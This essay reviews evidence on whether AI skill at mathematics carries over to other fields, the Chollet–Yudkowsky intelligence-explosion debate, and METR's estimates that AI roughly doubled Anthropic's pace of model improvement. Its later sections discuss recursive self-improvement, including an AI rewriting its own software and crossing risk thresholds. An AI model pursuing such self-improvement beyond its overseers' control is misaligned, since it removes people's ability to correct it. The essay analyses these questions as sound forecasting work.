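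Open problems have no known answers to practise on, so the results of 2026 are better evidence of originality. But Sanderson thinks what they imply for other work depends on how AI finds the solutions. Language models know many fields in depth, which helps them notice connections between fields, but few office jobs require this. He would be surprised if an AI's ability to build an important new theory had no effect on the rest of the economy. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls between connecting fields and building a new theory, since it combined a known strategy with a new construction.

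The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the habit of ranking all intelligent beings on a single scale. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly notice that a video is eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes. In 2025, AI agents that were already good at mathematics missed errors like this. If AI's strengths are arranged differently from ours, excellent work on one kind of task does not justify assuming ability at others, and a silly mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

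### Whether training in mathematics carries over

AI has improved at forecasting and freelance work while improving at mathematics. This does not show that one caused the other, because companies train their models on many kinds of task at once. A better test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what happens to its other abilities.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested over 20 publicly available models that did well on mathematical tests. The new tests covered other reasoning tasks, such as scientific questions, programming and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Gains in mathematics carried over to these tasks in some models but not in others.

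Those models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

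*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared five kinds of mathematical training to see whether learning to solve mathematical problems improves AI's general reasoning, as research suggests it does for people. Training on short worked solutions helped little with other kinds of reasoning and often harmed them. Reinforcement learning and imitating long solutions both helped. The two studies agree about reinforcement learning but seem to differ on imitation, perhaps because they used different starting models and solutions.

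Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and most of their tests outside mathematics also had definite answers. The studies are good evidence that some reasoning habits carry over to other subjects, such as working through a problem at length, but they do not show that the skill needed to prove a famous conjecture would help anyone run a clinical trial.

Larger models also improve in many areas after reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's general capability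 index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better loss. The reinforcement learning included much more than mathematics, so these figures don't show how much the mathematics contributed.

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski objects to the more ambitious claim that a machine which masters mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. He describes this as the pitch of several startups building AI that produces checkable proofs, and compares it to the Enlightenment hope of giving law and politics the certainty of mathematics. Prussia's legal code of 1794 had over 17,000 articles, intended to cover every possible case, but it left technical terms undefined and did not cover many situations. Judges could not rely on precedent either, so they had to use their own interpretation.

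Kucharski sees a similar problem in technical work. Someone who builds a statistical model must choose assumptions they can defend, and running the code does not show whether they chose well.

Kucharski's examples show that a formal system cannot settle what "fair" or "equal" should mean, but they are weaker evidence about whether mathematical skill carries over to other domains. A judge may reason better for having studied mathematics, even though no theorem decides the case. Unlike the Prussian code, an AI trained on mathematics can also read old judgments and argue about how they apply. Kucharski is right that success at proofs does not guarantee good judgement, but the two may still be related.

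### Chollet's argument from very intelligent people

Even if the skill carries over, it may bring smaller returns in other fields, where chance, opponents and shortages of other necessary inputs can limit what it achieves. François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, made a broader argument of this kind in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that our surroundings limit what we achieve more than our brains do. If brains were the main limit, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve major outstanding problems and gain exceptional control over their lives, which he says they don't.

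Lewis Terman followed some 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs from the 1920s onwards. The men earned doctorates about as often as the top 1 per cent in later American studies. Chollet therefore gave a misleading picture of the group when he wrote that most of them went into occupations as humble as policeman, seaman or filing clerk, although some did. Terman's test was also an imperfect measure of scientific ability. It excluded the young William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor.

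In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what much greater intelligence could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not show that people can't. The best human performance was also not a limit in Go. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in three days and far surpassed every human player, which no person could have done alone.

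Chollet also denied that there is such a thing as general intelligence. He cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is much more regular than a random one. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

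(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at about 67 per cent. It gives no advantage if the coin is fair, but it can learn any bias. It is therefore more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent, which is right only for a coin with that bias. Similarly, an ability can be useful across many real problems without working on every imaginable one.

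AI's success in mathematics supports Yudkowsky's view that the best human performance is not a limit. Go had already shown this for a closed game with fixed rules, but mathematics has an unlimited supply of questions. Chollet had written that mathematics was "not advancing significantly faster today than it did in 1920". That was no longer true by late 2026, when people and AI were solving well-known problems many times faster than before. Mathematicians had already had good libraries and fast computers for decades, so a shortage of thinking must have been holding the field back.

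But the same results support Chollet's view that intelligence depends on culture. The models learned from a literature that people had built over centuries, and people chose the problems. Mathematics also needs unusually little besides thought, so AI's success there can't show that thinking is the main limit in medicine.

### Intelligence that builds intelligence

Even if mathematical skill does not carry over directly to a field such as medicine, it might help indirectly by making AI better at AI research, which could then produce systems that are good at medicine. AI research is also the field in which better systems could help build still better ones.

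The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, considers a "proportionality thesis" to be the key issue. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, if one is more intelligent than another by some amount δ, the systems it can design will also be more intelligent by δ. More generally, each gain in intelligence might lead to a next gain k times as large. Suppose the first gain is 10 points on some scale:

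| k | Total gain after 5 generations | Total gain after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | just under 20, the most it can ever reach |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 74 | 1,867 |

Chalmers's thesis corresponds to k = 1. The value of k depends on how one measures intelligence, so the thesis is hard to test without an agreed scale.

Yudkowsky asks a similar question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using thinking to improve the thinker. He sets out three positions. If each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing, an AI's self-improvement will soon fade out. If AI behaves like the world economy, where people already reinvest their discoveries, growth will continue at a roughly exponential rate. Growth could be much faster if AI can rewrite its own software, which people have never been able to do with their brains. He adds that human ancestors evolved greater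 intelligence without needing exponentially more evolution for each improvement.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without this delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, but generation time matters for AI too. If a new model takes months to train and test, even a large value of k may produce slow growth at first.

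Results in mathematics provide little evidence about k. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not make Claude better at proving theorems, unless Anthropic later used it in training. AlphaProof's record even fits the pessimistic position, since enormous increases in computing brought only modest gains. But AlphaProof is a single network, and during 2026 newer systems solved much harder problems at similar cost. People helped design those systems, so evidence about k has to come from AI research itself.

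### Why AI research is a mixed case

Researchers can answer some questions in AI research with a number within minutes, for example by timing a program or measuring a small model's loss. Others, such as whether a method will help the largest models, may require an expensive training run, and researchers need judgement to decide which methods to test this way.

Small experiments can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows with scale. It also mentions that the standard method of scaling up models contained a mistake until researchers corrected it in 2022. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run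 but 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. He thinks such effects weaken the case for explosive progress only slightly, because companies probably measure the benefits of new methods every few months.

Even an accurate measurement may not show how capable a model is. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025. Tests of the models' abilities showed no similar acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

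### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This matters because greater skill at research would make little difference if AI progress came only from buying more chips. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves open whether the strongest models used more.

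Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60, compared with about 3 in an earlier study covering 2012 to 2023.

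A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the high figure mostly reflects two models whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. The commenter expects the method to give a result similar to earlier estimates if those two models are excluded. A factor of around six is therefore a more reasonable guide than 60, though that is still very fast progress.

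Training on checkable problems seems to have contributed to AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Mathematics may therefore have helped AI progress more by providing training problems than by producing theorems.

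### How far AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which they took from March 2024 to October 2025. Their estimates depend on the method:

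| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this figure. Ben Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The rate of improvement on messier work may differ.

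The result was still higher than some informed people had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

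If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because progress also comes from larger training runs, doubling it would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at a factor of about 12.

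Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled why a large increase in code output need not speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a project's time, for example, making it instantaneous would at most double the project's pace.

Other critics accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI is the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the reason. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain a year later, and that gain would not keep growing.

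Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, including AI's, and C is computing for experiments. If both double, so does progress, and nearly half of the increase comes from computing. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 per cent. One could still give AI credit for the extra computing if the company bought it because of AI. But the distinction matters for the future, because a company cannot buy chips as quickly as it can start more copies of a model.

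Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into steps. Better AI provides more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first step and also count against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents extra labour from helping at all. But he finds it plausible that computing power will become a serious bottleneck later, so he thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

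The current speedup is too small to settle this. The table compares Greenblatt's model, with computing held fixed, and Benjamin Jones's formula for research with bottlenecks, assuming that thinking makes up half of the work:

| Research labour becomes more productive by a factor of | Progress in Greenblatt's model | Progress in Jones's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 3.9 times | 2.4 times |
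| 100 | 13 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 | 45 times | 3.8 times |
| any amount, without limit | no limit | at most 4 times |

In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress 50-fold, which is close to the result from Greenblatt's model. The informal estimate of 12 from Anthropic's staff and Cotra's view that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast together fit Jones's formula better. But they would also fit Greenblatt's model if new ideas are becoming harder to find, as Cotra assumes.

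More detailed records could help separate these explanations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing between uses. If AI's share of the work kept growing while computing for experiments grew no faster than before, Greenblatt's model would predict that the acceleration continues, and Jones's formula that it levels off.
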